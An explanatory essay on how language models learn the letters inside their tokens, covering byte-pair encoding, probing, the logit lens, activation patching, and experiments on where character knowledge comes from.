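# What language models know about the characters inside their tokens

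## Tokens, characters and three senses of knowing

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts well which piece of text comes next. These pieces are called tokens, and many of them are whole words or parts of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens and passes the model one number for each. The number doesn't encode the token's spelling, so the model can learn about the letters in a word only from the way tokens occur together in the training text.

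Models learn a good deal this way and usually spell a word correctly on request, so it is odd that they miscount letters. A commenter on the essay *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* told GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, to write "strawberry" one letter per line and keep a running count of the r's, and the model reached the right total, three. The commenter wrote that old models skip the spelling step by default and answer from memory. By November 2025 the most advanced models counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly, according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), but Google's Gemini still miscounted when the word was misspelled with one extra r and a stray parenthesis.

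### How text becomes tokens

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015), Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted this old compression method to split words. To build a vocabulary from a sample of text, the method starts with single characters, counts every adjacent pair, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats.

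Their toy sample contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. (This example omits the marker they put at the end of each word.) The pair e-s occurs in "newest" and "widest", so 6 + 3 = 9 times. The pair s-t also occurs nine times, and no pair occurs more often. If ties go to the pair that comes first, merge 1 produces "es". Now "es" followed by t occurs nine times, so merge 2 produces "est". The count for w-e has fallen from eight to two, because the second e of "newest" is now part of "est". The highest remaining count is seven, for l-o, so merge 3 produces "lo", and merge 4 adds the w to make "low".

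Each of these instructions is a merge rule. To split a new word, the tokenizer starts from single characters and applies the rules in the order it learned them. "Lowest" never occurred in the sample, yet it becomes two tokens, low + est. The typo "lowset" swaps the e and the s and becomes four tokens, low + s + e + t. The rule that makes "es" doesn't apply to it because no e is followed by an s.

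Real tokenizers work the same way on a larger scale. They commonly start from the 256 possible byte values instead of letters, and the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 entries (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025, *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*). Because merges depend on how often pieces appear together, the resulting tokens need not match the meaningful parts of a word. In an example from the web tutorial *Tokens & Embeddings / Tokenization*, GPT-4's tokenizer splits "unbelievable" into un + belie + vable when the word stands alone but keeps it whole when a space comes before it.

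The space matters because tokenizers usually treat it as part of the word that follows. Capitals matter too, since "R" and "r" are different characters and a merge rule for one does not apply to the other. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, list several ways the tokenizer of the GPT models they studied splits "dictionary". *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) lists splits for upper and lower case, and a teaching notebook from the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, *BPE Tokenization using tiktoken*, has examples of stretched spellings.

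| Text | Tokenizer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| dictionary (no space before it) | GPT | d + ictionary |
| dictionary (after a space) | GPT | dictionary |
| dicionary (typo, no space) | GPT | d + icion + ary |
| running | Llama 3 | running |
| RUNNING | Llama 3 | RUN + NING |
| RuNnInG | Llama 3 | Ru + N + n + In + G |
| craaaazy (after a space) | GPT-4 | cra + aa + azy |

A person sees at once that the first three rows are the same word, but the model receives quite different sequences of numbers. The number for the whole-word token does not appear among the numbers for the pieces of the typo.

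People often report the split of "strawberry" wrongly. In cl100k_base, GPT-4's tokenizer, the word without a space before it becomes str + aw + berry, and *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024) gives the token numbers as 496, 675 and 15717. The blog post *strawberry tokenisation* gave the split as straw + berry until a correction in December 2025. The three pieces contain one r, none and two. In GPT-4o's newer tokenizer, "strawberry" after a space is a single token, number 101830, according to *LLMs can't see pixels or characters*. The split therefore depends on the tokenizer, and companies sometimes change theirs. Simon Willison, a software developer who publishes a token-counting tool, noted in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 seemed to be the first of Anthropic's Claude models to change tokenizers. Anthropic said the new tokenizer could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens for the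 same text.

Because the merge rules have a fixed order, the same text always yields the same tokens. This is the text's standard tokenization, which papers call canonical, but the vocabulary nearly always permits others. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "cat" after a space, which has its own token but could also be encoded as space + cat or space + c + at. At the extreme, character-level tokenization bypasses the merges and feeds the model every character as its own token.

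### From tokens to predictions

A token's number serves only to pick out one row of a large table. That row, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, is the token's embedding. Training sets the values in the table. Any information the model has about a token's letters before it takes context into account must be in that row.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. The list of numbers at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state. Information flows only forwards through the text, so the hidden state at "str" cannot contain information from the "berry" that follows, while the state at "berry" can combine all three pieces. At the last position, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix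 with one row for every token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score called a logit. The model turns the logits into probabilities, picks a next token, and repeats the process with that token added to the text.

This partly explains the commenter's experiment. To give a count immediately, the model has to gather letters from up to three positions, count the r's, and have the total ready where the answer begins, all in one pass through the layers. If it writes the letters out first, each r becomes a separate token in the context, and attention can pick out the r's individually.

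### Looking inside: probes, the logit lens and activation patching

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from embeddings or hidden states. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of twelve open models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, to read how often a given letter occurs in a word. Each probe multiplies the hidden state **h** by a learned matrix *W* to get one score per possible count, and predicts the count with the highest score. On words the probes had not been trained on, accuracy at the word's last token was above 80% in most layers. The models themselves did little better than guessing when asked for the count.

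A good probe score can also come from the probe itself or from the choice of test words, so researchers use controls to rule this out. Kaushal and Mahowald trained the same kind of probe on random embeddings, which contain no information about letters, and measured its score. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, compared their probes with predictors that had no access to the model and used only simple facts about the word, such as its length. A letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word, so length alone predicted the letter count 44% of the time, against 31% for always guessing the most common count. The probe beat the best of these simple predictors in only 2 of 16 models. Balancing the words by length was not enough, partly because about half of the questions with the answer three were about the letter e. Once the researchers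 had removed these shortcuts too, the probe did better in 14 of 16 models. Datta and colleagues ran no control tasks, on the ground that no test word appeared in training. That rules out memorization, but they too sampled words by letter count, so length may have helped their probes. The 80% is probably best taken as an upper estimate of what the hidden states contributed.

The logit lens needs no training. It takes a hidden state from partway through the network and applies the final matrix to it directly, skipping the remaining layers. This gives the next token that the model would predict at that depth. Datta and colleagues tracked the gap between the probabilities of the model's eventual wrong answer and the correct count. The gap widened in the last layers, which they interpret as late components suppressing a correct answer. The widening alone does not establish suppression, because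 it would also occur if both answers had almost no probability until late and the wrong one then rose. The lens also misses information in a form that the final matrix does not pick up, though a probe may still find it because it has its own matrix.

Activation patching moves a state from one run of the model into another to find out whether that state matters. In one version, Datta and colleagues ran a "clean" prompt asking for the number of a's in "apple" and saved the hidden states. They then ran a "corrupted" prompt with "ada" in place of "apple", and at one layer and one position overwrote the hidden state with the saved one. Their measure, Δ, is the logit of the clean prompt's correct answer (here 1) minus the average logit of its two strongest rivals. The share of the clean behaviour that the swap restores is

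restored = (Δ patched − Δ corrupted) / (Δ clean − Δ corrupted)

If Δ is 2 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after the swap, the swap has restored half of the difference between the two runs. A restored fraction of zero means the state made no difference, and a negative one means it pushed the model away from the right answer. Because the swap is an intervention, it can support causal claims, which a probe or the logit lens cannot do alone. But it carries over everything the state holds about "apple", so the restored preference may not come from the word's letters.

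### Decodable, used, expressed

Saying that a model knows how many r's are in "strawberry" can mean at least three things. The count may be decodable, meaning that a well-controlled probe recovers it from the hidden states. It may be used, meaning that changing the information changes the model's later computation. Or it may be expressed, meaning that the model gives the right answer.

Each sense can hold without the next. Suppose that a probe reads "three" from the hidden state at "berry", but altering this information doesn't change the logit of any digit. The count is then decodable but unused. Suppose instead that the original state raises the logit of "3" compared with the altered state, but "2" still has the highest logit. The model then uses the count but doesn't express it.

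Acharya and colleagues come close to a real case of the first kind. They placed each word in a sentence that states only that the word appears in it. In all 16 models, a probe could recover the word's last letter from the word's own tokens, although nothing in the sentence required it. They state explicitly that this does not show that the model uses the letter. In the smallest models, the probe was about 42 percentage points more accurate on the last letter than the model's own answers, but in the largest models the difference almost vanished. Some of the gap may come from the comparison itself, since the probe learned from hundreds of labelled examples and the model was given three.

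A model that has memorized "three" as the answer to the famous strawberry question can also express the count without using any letters, so an invented word is a better test. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models on that question.

### Spelling, shape and layout

So far, "character knowledge" has meant spelling, or which letters a token contains and in what order. Text has two other properties that a person sees at a glance but a token number does not encode.

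One is the visible shape of a character, its glyph. Computers store characters as code numbers from the Unicode standard, and these numbers do not describe the shapes. The Latin "a" is number 97 and the Cyrillic "а" is number 1072, but they look the same in most typefaces. Such lookalikes are called homoglyphs. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a set of models and tests for comparing tokenizers, includes swapping one for the other among its test cases because this changes the tokens but not the appearance. Perfect spelling would not help a model here, because even if it received every character separately, it would get a code for each and no picture. *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* suggests asking a model to count the strokes in the Chinese character 罐.

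The other is layout, the arrangement of characters on the page. It carries the meaning in tables and in ASCII art, where pictures are drawn with ordinary characters over several lines. Tokenizers can merge a line break with other characters. In the Charlotte notebook, GPT-4's tokenizer merges the comma at the end of a line of verse with the line break after it. Two characters line up vertically when the same number of characters comes before each on its line, and a model has to work out that number because its tokens vary in length. The same essay's author reports that Claude failed a grid puzzle presented as screenshots but solved it as ASCII art with one token per cell. This is a single anecdote, and the switch from image to text changed more than the alignment, but with one token per cell the model could find a column by counting tokens.

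## What a token's embedding reveals about its letters

A token's embedding and spelling are the same wherever it occurs, so the embedding table is the obvious place to look for any stored spellings. Some researchers have trained a probe to write out the whole token from its embedding. Others have trained one to answer a single yes-or-no question, such as whether the token contains a k.

### Writing out the whole token

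The more demanding test came first. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, built a small language model that works in single characters and has one embedding as its only clue. They called it SpellingBee. From the embedding of "cats" it should produce c, then a, then t, then s. It gives a spelling c₁ … cₙ the probability

P(c₁ … cₙ | **e**) = P(c₁ | **e**) × P(c₂ | **e**, c₁) × … × P(cₙ | **e**, c₁ … cₙ₋₁)

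where **e** is the embedding. Training adjusts the probe so that this product becomes large for correct spellings. The embeddings stay fixed throughout, so the probe can learn to read them but can't add anything to them.

Itzhak and Levy tried this on GPT-2 Medium, on two sizes of RoBERTa (a 2019 model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text), and on AraBERT, a similar model for Arabic. The largest of these have about 350 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In each run they held back 1,000 random tokens for testing and trained SpellingBee on 32,000 others.

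The choice of those 32,000 matters because a probe trained on "dog" can probably spell "dogs" just because the two embeddings are close together, even if neither contains anything about letters. So Itzhak and Levy ran the test three times, first with no filter. For the second run, they removed from the training pool the 20 tokens with the most similar embeddings to each test token. For the third, they also removed every token that shares a lemma, or dictionary form, with a test token, so that "diver" could not help with "diving". The table gives the percentage of test tokens that SpellingBee spelled without any mistake.

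| Model | No filter | Without similar tokens | Also without shared lemmas | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Base | 27.3 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 0.0 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 31.8 | 18.2 | 17.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 32.9 | 17.9 | 16.5 | 0.0 |
| AraBERT-Large | 40.9 | 21.9 | 19.5 | 0.0 |

The paper's abstract gives "up to a third of the vocabulary", the unfiltered figure for the English models. The strict splits cut it to about a sixth. The lower figure is the safer estimate, though it may be a little too low. If embeddings encode spelling, tokens with similar spellings will tend to have similar embeddings, so the filter removes some of the most useful legitimate examples.

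A sixth is well above the baseline, since the same probe trained on random vectors did not spell a single token correctly. This control produced English-looking nonsense, such as "fomparing" for "Reed". With the real embeddings, SpellingBee spelled "Reed" as "Redd" and "break" as "breach", although it also spelled "find" as "wive". Itzhak and Levy checked 100 of its errors by hand and found that most overlapped heavily with the right answer, often in the first few letters. Long tokens were the main difficulty, and with similar tokens filtered out, the probe spelled hardly any token of six or more characters exactly.

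A low score doesn't prove that the letters are absent from an embedding. Itzhak and Levy also tested CharacterBERT, which builds its word embeddings from characters. On whole words with the strictest split, SpellingBee spelled 12.9% correctly from CharacterBERT's embeddings, only three points more than the 9.9% it spelled from those of RoBERTa-Base, which doesn't receive the letters as input.

### Giving the model its spellings in advance

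If models learn some spelling on their own, they might learn faster when their embeddings already encode it. To test this, Itzhak and Levy started from random embeddings and trained them with SpellingBee until they encoded each token's spelling. A new probe could then spell 93.5% of held-out tokens exactly, compared with 17.7% for the ordinary RoBERTa-Large. An embedding of this size evidently has room for a spelling, so lack of space does not explain the lower figure.

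They then trained two identical RoBERTa-Large models on English Wikipedia for 24 hours, or about 16,000 steps, one starting from these embeddings and the other from random ones. The first model's early advantage disappeared within 1,000 steps, after which the two models' validation losses (their errors on held-out text) never differed by more than 0.01.

Itzhak and Levy suggest that a model can quickly learn most of the character information it needs from plain tokens. But the result would look the same if predicting a missing word on Wikipedia rarely depended on its letters, because the loss averages over all missing words and a benefit limited to puns, typos or spelling questions would barely change it. The experiment does show that ordinary training does little to reward a model for using perfect spelling, which may be part of why models end up with imperfect spelling.

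### One question per letter

Kaushal and Mahowald tried to predict much less from a token's embedding, only whether the token contains a given letter. They trained 26 classifiers, one for each letter. Very few tokens contain a z, so a classifier for z that always predicted "no" would be nearly perfect on the raw vocabulary. They therefore gave each classifier equal numbers of tokens with and without its letter. They also kept all tokens with the same lemma together in either the training set or the test set.

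Their measure is the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall R (the share of tokens containing the letter that the probe finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On balanced data, guessing scores about 50 out of 100. GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, scored 93.7, against 48.4 for the control with random embeddings. RoBERTa scored 86.4, GPT-2 84.3, and two versions of BERT, an older fill-in-the-blank model from Google, 77.5 and 78.5. Even GloVe, a table of word vectors with no network on top of it, scored 67.6.

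The effect also appears in other languages and alphabets. On the Multilingual BART model, the probe scored 81.4 for Cyrillic, 81.0 for Latin, 78.6 for Devanagari and 76.4 for Arabic, while controls scored between 39 and 52. The order of the scripts probably means little, because the Arabic score varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 10.5). These tests were also easier than the English one, because forms of the same word could appear in both the training and test data.

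In a harder variant, the probe received two embeddings and had to predict whether one token occurs inside the other, as "ome" does in "some". GPT-J's embeddings scored 86.6, but random embeddings scored 70.0. Some tokens, such as "en", occur inside many others, and a probe can learn to predict "yes" whenever it receives one of them. GPT-J's margin over random embeddings was about 17 points, compared with 45 on single letters.

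Kaushal and Mahowald also checked where GPT-J's probe did well. Recall was only slightly higher for first letters (95.2) than for second letters (94.5), even though the training text must contain many alphabetical lists, which could make first letters easier to learn. The probe still beat chance for letters ten or more characters into a token. It did better on short tokens than long ones and, if anything, slightly better on rare tokens than frequent ones, whereas Itzhak and Levy's probe, SpellingBee, did better on frequent tokens. These findings may not conflict, because frequent tokens tend to be short, and Itzhak and Levy say they could not tell whether frequency or length helped their probe.

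### Token length and the letter z

Length causes a more serious problem for yes-or-no probes. Suppose one letter in ten is an e. A three-letter token then contains an e with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, and a ten-letter token with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A probe that detects only a token's length will beat a coin toss by answering "yes" for long tokens. Embeddings do carry information about length, partly because short words tend to be common function words.

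Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, repeated the measurement without this shortcut. For each letter, they matched the length distributions of the tokens with and without it. The table compares their accuracy with the 2022 scores.

| Model | 2022 score (F1) | 2026, lengths not matched (% correct) | 2026, lengths matched (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
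| GPT-J | 93.7 | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-2 | 84.3 | 79.4 | 75.5 |
| BERT (uncased) | 77.5 | 69.1 | 67.1 |

Matching the lengths lowers the scores by two to four points. Length can't explain the further drop from the first column to the second. In a footnote, Sato and Sasano attribute that drop to a reporting problem. They conclude from a graph in the 2022 paper that its headline scores hold only for the letter z.

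The 2022 paper's figures support most of this. Kaushal and Mahowald describe 93.7 as an average over all 26 letters. But they report that the probe did worst on U, A, O and E, with scores between 83 and 86, and best on rare letters such as J, W, X, Q and Z, which all scored over 93. Even if the four vowels had all scored 86, the other 22 letters would need to average 95.1 for the overall mean to be 93.7. MW and JB, in *Linear encoding of character level information in GPT-J*, a post on the forum LessWrong, read the same graph as running from about 83 to about 94. If the maximum is near 94, the 22 letters can't average 95.1. It is harder to confirm from the text whether 93.7 is the score for Z, because four other letters also scored over 93.

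The letter-by-letter results are consistent with an average in the high eighties, and Sato and Sasano's unmatched score of 88.0 is in that range. The comparison is loose because they report accuracy instead of F1 and pool all test cases, which gives common letters more weight.

The main finding still holds when lengths are matched. All three models score lower, but they remain well above 50 and in the same order. The best model looks less reliable, though. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022) summarized the original result as the best models being wrong about 10% of the time, but with lengths matched, the probe on GPT-J's embeddings is wrong 16% of the time.

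The other 2022 results are less certain. Sato and Sasano worked only on English, so the scores for the four scripts have not been corrected for length, and those scores may have the same averaging problem. The recall figures of about 95 also look high beside letter scores of 83 to 94. This could be because recall ignores false alarms, or because of the same reporting error. The evidence that short tokens have an advantage is stronger. In a small model that Sato and Sasano trained themselves, the length-matched probe was right 80.4% of the time for tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% of the time for tokens of seven or more.

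### Scoring without spelling

Even with lengths matched, a probe can predict whether a token contains a letter without any information about spelling. Kaushal and Mahowald point out that roughly 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, mostly because of the ending "-ly". An embedding that encodes only that a word is an adverb therefore helps the probe predict whether the word contains a y.

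A probe can predict whether a word contains a y better than chance just by recognizing adverbs. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 words are adverbs, and that 240 of the 2,000 contain a y, including 85 of the adverbs. A balanced test uses these 240 words and 240 of the 1,760 without a y, and about two of the sampled words without a y will be adverbs. A probe that answers "yes" for every adverb and "no" for every other word gets 85 of the words with a y right and about 238 of the words without one, or 323 out of 480. That is 67% correct, the same as BERT's average in the length-matched test, even though this probe uses no information about letters.

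GPT-J's probe seems to detect y partly through the adverb ending "-ly". The four tokens it was most confident contained a y were "lly", "selectively", "subtly" and "mechanically". Keeping each lemma out of either the training or the test set doesn't prevent this, because these words have different lemmas and share only the ending. When Kaushal and Mahowald gave a probe only predicted word classes and name categories, it scored 64.9 for y, against 48.7 for its control.

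Grammar can't be the whole explanation, though. The same labels gave only 53.5 for q, which isn't used in English word endings, but q was among the easiest letters to find in GPT-J's actual embeddings. Finding where the rest of the information comes from requires experiments that vary the training itself.

### From the embedding to the model's answer

GPT-J often fails to express letters that may be decodable from its embeddings. MW and JB found that even linear probes, which only compute a weighted sum of the embedding's 4,096 numbers, came close to the 2022 scores. But when they asked GPT-J whether a word contained a given letter, it did little better than guessing and tended to answer "yes" to everything. It could often spell the same words when they let it write one letter at a time.

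They also found evidence that GPT-J uses what its embeddings contain about first letters. A linear probe for "begins with h" amounts to a direction **w** in the space of embeddings, and one can push an embedding **e** away from it:

**e**′ = **e** − k × (**e** · **w** / **w** · **w**) **w**

Setting k = 1 removes the part of the embedding that lies along **w**, and setting k = 2 flips that part to the opposite side. MW and JB put the altered embeddings back into GPT-J and asked for the first letter. At k = 1 the model was still right for about 94.5% of tokens. At k = 2 it was wrong for 25%, and 91% of its wrong answers were another letter from the same token, most often the second. For "hatred" the answer changed from h to a, but GPT-J still defined the word as a strong feeling of dislike.

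So the direction affects the model's answers, and the intervention can change the letter without destroying the token's meaning. But the direction is not the model's only source of first-letter information, or removing it at k = 1 would have done far more damage. GPT-J seems to store first letters in several overlapping ways.

### Which letters, but not in what order

A presence probe supports only the fairly modest conclusion that a token's embedding carries more information correlated with its letters than its length or grammatical role alone would give. Even correct answers to all 26 questions would not give a spelling, because they leave out the order of the letters and how often each one occurs. "Listen", "silent" and "enlist" have the same answers, and the answers for "strawberry" would be the same if it had one r instead of three. Accuracy differs accordingly between the two kinds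 of probe. On GPT-2 models of slightly different sizes, the yes-or-no probe is right 75.5% of the time, while SpellingBee spells 16.5% of tokens exactly.

How much the unordered letters reveal about position depends on the position. Six different letters can stand in 720 orders, but English rules out most of them and is especially restrictive about word endings. Among the simple predictors that Acharya and colleagues used as controls, the best ones that saw only a word's length and its unordered letters named the last letter correctly 55% of the time and the first letter 48% of the time. For questions about a numbered position, such as the second letter, the figure was 17%. (The predictors apparently did not receive the position number, which makes that figure lower than it need be.)

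Embeddings contain information beyond the unordered letters, at least about the two ends of a word. Acharya and colleagues trained probes on a word's own tokens, and the probes beat these predictors for the first, last and most frequent letter in all 16 models, which have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The probes averaged about 97% for the first letter and 85% for the last. Roughly 70% of the advantage was already present in the embeddings, before the first layer. The advantage did not grow reliably with model size, which is surprising given how far GPT-J was ahead of GPT-2. The growth may level off before a billion parameters, or GPT-J's lead may have had other causes, such as its training data.

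Some of the result for last letters may again have little to do with spelling. Acharya and colleagues kept whole words separate between training and test data, but not the tokens inside them. If a training word and a test word both end in the token "ing", a probe that has learned from the first that this token goes with g will get the second right. This can't happen with single tokens. Their first letter is still easy to find in newer models, but later letters are not. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, read the first letter from the embedding with over 80% accuracy in three of four models, and accuracy fell with each later position.

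## How models learn letters they are never shown

Kaushal and Mahowald studied two clues a model could use to learn the letters in its tokens: the link between grammar and word endings, and the many ways a tokenizer can split forms of the same word. Sato and Sasano later trained small models on deliberately damaged text to find out which clues matter.

### Grammar

A token's grammatical role hints at some of its letters, as the y in adverbs shows. To measure how much this helps overall, Kaushal and Mahowald trained their probe for all 26 letters on labels for word class and type of name instead of embeddings. The probe averaged 52.3 with labels from spaCy, a widely used program for tagging text, and 49.7 with random labels.

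spaCy expects whole words, and many tokens are only fragments. Kaushal and Mahowald therefore built a second tagger that predicts the labels from GPT-J's embeddings, and with these labels the probe scored 61.2. That figure may overstate what grammar contributes. The second tagger outputs a probability for each of about 50 labels instead of picking one, and because it computes them from the embedding, they may carry traces of spelling that have nothing to do with grammar.

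Even 61.2 is far below what the same kind of probe scores on GPT-J's embeddings. The pattern across letters also differs. Grammar helps most with s, y and e, with a sharp peak at s, where the scores from the embeddings rise only slightly. Many words also offer hardly any grammatical clue to their spelling. *The “spelling miracle”*, a 2023 forum post about the spelling abilities of OpenAI's GPT-3, gives the example of "Phoenix", which GPT-3 could spell even though little about an American city or a mythical bird points to those letters.

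### Many ways to split one word

Spaces, capitals and typos change how a word is split into tokens, so the same word appears in training data as many different token sequences. Kaushal and Mahowald searched a sixth of the Pile, GPT-J's training corpus, for 466 common long words and their near misspellings. They found an average of more than 200 different token sequences per word. Capitals and spaces accounted for about 18 of these, and most of the rest probably came from misspellings.

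Kaushal and Mahowald argue that learning the letters is a more general solution than memorizing each variant separately, because it also covers variants that never occurred in training. *The "spelling miracle"* objects that this explains why spelling would be useful to a model but not how the model learns it during training.

Kaushal and Mahowald tested the idea with continuous bag-of-words (CBOW), an older method that learns one embedding per token by predicting the token from its neighbours. They trained the embeddings on 1.1 billion characters of text. For a chosen share of words, they replaced GPT-J's usual split with a random split into two valid tokens. "Schematics", normally sche + mat + ics, might become schema + tics or schematic + s. The probe scored 63.2 without random splits, 66.0 with 5% of words split at random, 65.6 with 10%, and 62.3 with 50%. They suggest that in such a small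 corpus, too many random splits make each token occur too rarely.

The CBOW result also suggests a partial answer to the objection. If the first token of "schematics" is sometimes "sche", sometimes "schema" and sometimes "schematic", all three tokens occur among the same neighbouring words, so training should give them similar embeddings. These tokens also share their first letters, so tokens with letters in common would end up close together, and a probe could use this even though the model had not learned to spell.

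The gain in the CBOW experiment was less than three points. In *StochasTok*, Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained a 50-million-parameter model on text with some tokens randomly split into two smaller ones. Then they fine-tuned it, with standard tokenization, on word games such as picking which of four words has the most n's or ends in "ad". It soon answered almost perfectly, while a model trained only on standard tokenization never reached high accuracy. The benefit also appeared at 275 million parameters. A model already trained for 30,000 ordinary steps could catch up with 2,000 more steps on randomly split text. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), including Sims, confirmed the advantage at 50 million parameters.

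Varied splitting can teach a model letters, but it doesn't always need to be added artificially. Steger and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, pretrained in the ordinary way, and it learned the same games. The natural variation in how words were split in its much larger training corpus may have been enough, or the model may have relied on other clues.

### Scrambling the training text

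To separate the clues, Sato and Sasano trained nanoGPT, a model with the same number of layers as the smallest GPT-2, on about 13 billion tokens of English web text. They then repeated the training on two altered versions of the text.

The first alteration replaces each item in the vocabulary with a random string, so "she" might become "wij" everywhere it appears. This preserves grammar and sentence meaning, but a word's letters no longer have anything to do with its meaning or role. The second alteration replaces every letter at random each time it occurs, so "she" might be "xwe" in one place and "dmj" two words later. This preserves only spaces, word lengths and capitals. Sato and Sasano trained models on each version, both with a BPE tokenizer and with each whole word as one token. The table gives the accuracy of their length-matched letter probe, for which guessing scores 50%.

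| Training text | BPE tokens | Whole words as tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Natural English | 66.7 | 61.2 |
| Consistent nonsense words | 53.8 | 50.0 |
| Random letters each time | 58.2 | 50.0 |

The whole-word column is easier to interpret. Consistent replacement leaves the model's training data essentially unchanged, because the token for "she" still occurs in all the same places and only its spelling is different. The probe then has to predict arbitrary letters, so it should score 50.0. The 11 points between 50.0 and 61.2 must therefore come from real links between English spelling and how words occur, which Sato and Sasano describe as associations between form and meaning. But the replacement also breaks alphabetical lists, rhymes and words spelled out letter by letter, so those could account for some of the 11 points.

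In the BPE column, the probe scored 58.2 on random letters. Sato and Sasano had expected about 50, since no linguistic pattern remains. The tokenizer itself must be the source of the difference.

Another odd result is that consistent nonsense words gave a lower score than random letters, although they preserve more structure. Sato and Sasano do not explain this. One likely reason is that a nonsense word with a fixed spelling can become a single token if it is common enough, whereas random strings rarely repeat, so the tokenizer has to split most of them. More splits leave more traces of the tokenizer's rules. If that is right, the contributions of the different clues don't simply add up, because changing the text also changes how often the tokenizer splits words.

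### How merge rules give letters away

Sato and Sasano illustrate the tokenizer's effect with the made-up word "abcd", preceded by a space (written here as _). Suppose the merge rules include, in order of priority, _ + a, b + c, c + d, _a + b, and bc + d. The middle column of the table shows these rules applied in that order, and the right-hand column shows them applied with c + d moved ahead of b + c.

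| Step | b + c has priority | c + d has priority |
|---|---|---|
| Start | _ , a, b, c, d | _ , a, b, c, d |
| Join the space to a | _a, b, c, d | _a, b, c, d |
| Apply the higher of the two rules | _a, bc, d | _a, b, cd |
| Apply the next rule that fits | _a, bcd | _ab, cd |

Swapping two rules moved the boundary between the tokens. More generally, when b + c has a high priority, b and c usually merge before either can join another neighbour, so a token that ends in b seldom comes directly before one that begins with c. This is true of all tokens that begin with c, whatever their other letters are. A model trained to predict the next token learns such regularities, which gives the embeddings of these tokens something in common, even if the model has no notion of the letter c. The probe, which receives labelled examples, can find the shared pattern and connect it with the letter.

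In their tokenized random text, Sato and Sasano found, as expected, that letter pairs with lower-priority merge rules were more often split across two tokens.

They then tested the mechanism with an artificial tokenizer. Its 36,556 tokens are all the strings of one to three lowercase letters, with and without a space in front. They shuffled the priorities of the merge rules so that these had no connection with English. After training on random-letter text with this tokenizer, the probe was right 62.4% of the time. Next, they replaced every token in the tokenized text with a random one of the same length, keeping the spaces. This destroyed the statistics that the merge rules had produced, and accuracy fell to 50.1%. Merge rules alone can therefore make letters decodable, even in text that contains no language.

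The accuracy depended heavily on where the letter stood in the token.

| Position of the token | First letter | Second letter | Third letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a space | 49.8 | 54.4 | 90.6 |
| Inside a word | 73.8 | 61.2 | 72.5 |

The mechanism explains most of this pattern. The artificial tokenizer always begins by joining a space to the next letter. Because this merge happens whatever the letter is, it gives no evidence of a word's first letter. The third letter of the same token borders the next token, and which tokens can follow depends on what that letter could have merged with. In tokens inside a word, the first and third letters both border other tokens, and the probe identifies them more easily than the middle letter.

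This experiment probably exaggerates the effect in ordinary models. Random text forces the tokenizer to split nearly every word, whereas many common English words are single tokens with a space on either side. Merge rules provide evidence about a token's letters only where a word is split, so models should learn less from them about tokens that usually stand alone.

### Spelling rules between neighbouring tokens

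English spelling also limits which tokens can appear next to each other. The letters "ck", for example, rarely begin a word and tend to follow a short vowel. If a model learns which tokens can follow which, it indirectly learns something about their letters.

Sato and Sasano isolated this clue with a tokenizer that has no merge rules and cuts each word after every three letters, so "enterprise" becomes ent + erp + ris + e. After training on natural English, the probe was right 80.3% of the time for tokens inside a word but only 50.1% for tokens at the start of one. Sato and Sasano attribute the 30-point difference to spelling rules, because a token at the start of a word has no earlier piece to constrain it.

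The high score inside words is good evidence for spelling rules, but the score of 50.1 is hard to explain. A missing left-hand neighbour should lower the score, but not to chance, because "ent" also limits what can follow it. In the artificial tokenizer, the following token was enough to make the third letter highly decodable. Short words such as "cat" are also complete tokens here, and models trained on whole words reached 61.2% without information from neighbouring pieces. Until someone explains the 50.1, the 30-point difference is probably not a reliable measure of how much spelling rules contribute.

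The comparison with BPE calls for similar caution. On BPE tokens of up to three letters, the probe scored 75.3% at the start of a word and 86.2% inside one. Sato and Sasano attribute BPE's 25-point advantage at the start of a word to merge rules. But the two tokenizers also produce different tokens. BPE builds its tokens from frequent strings, so a short token at the start of a word is more likely to be a word or a meaningful prefix.

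### Sound, meaning and word endings

When every token is a whole word, a model can't learn letters from merge rules or neighbouring pieces, so Sato and Sasano used this setting to study clues that don't depend on the tokenizer. One is the link between sound and meaning. "Slip", "slide" and "slope" all have to do with sliding, and "grab", "grasp" and "grip" with holding. Words that share a beginning like these may have similar embeddings, and the probe could use that similarity to predict their letters.

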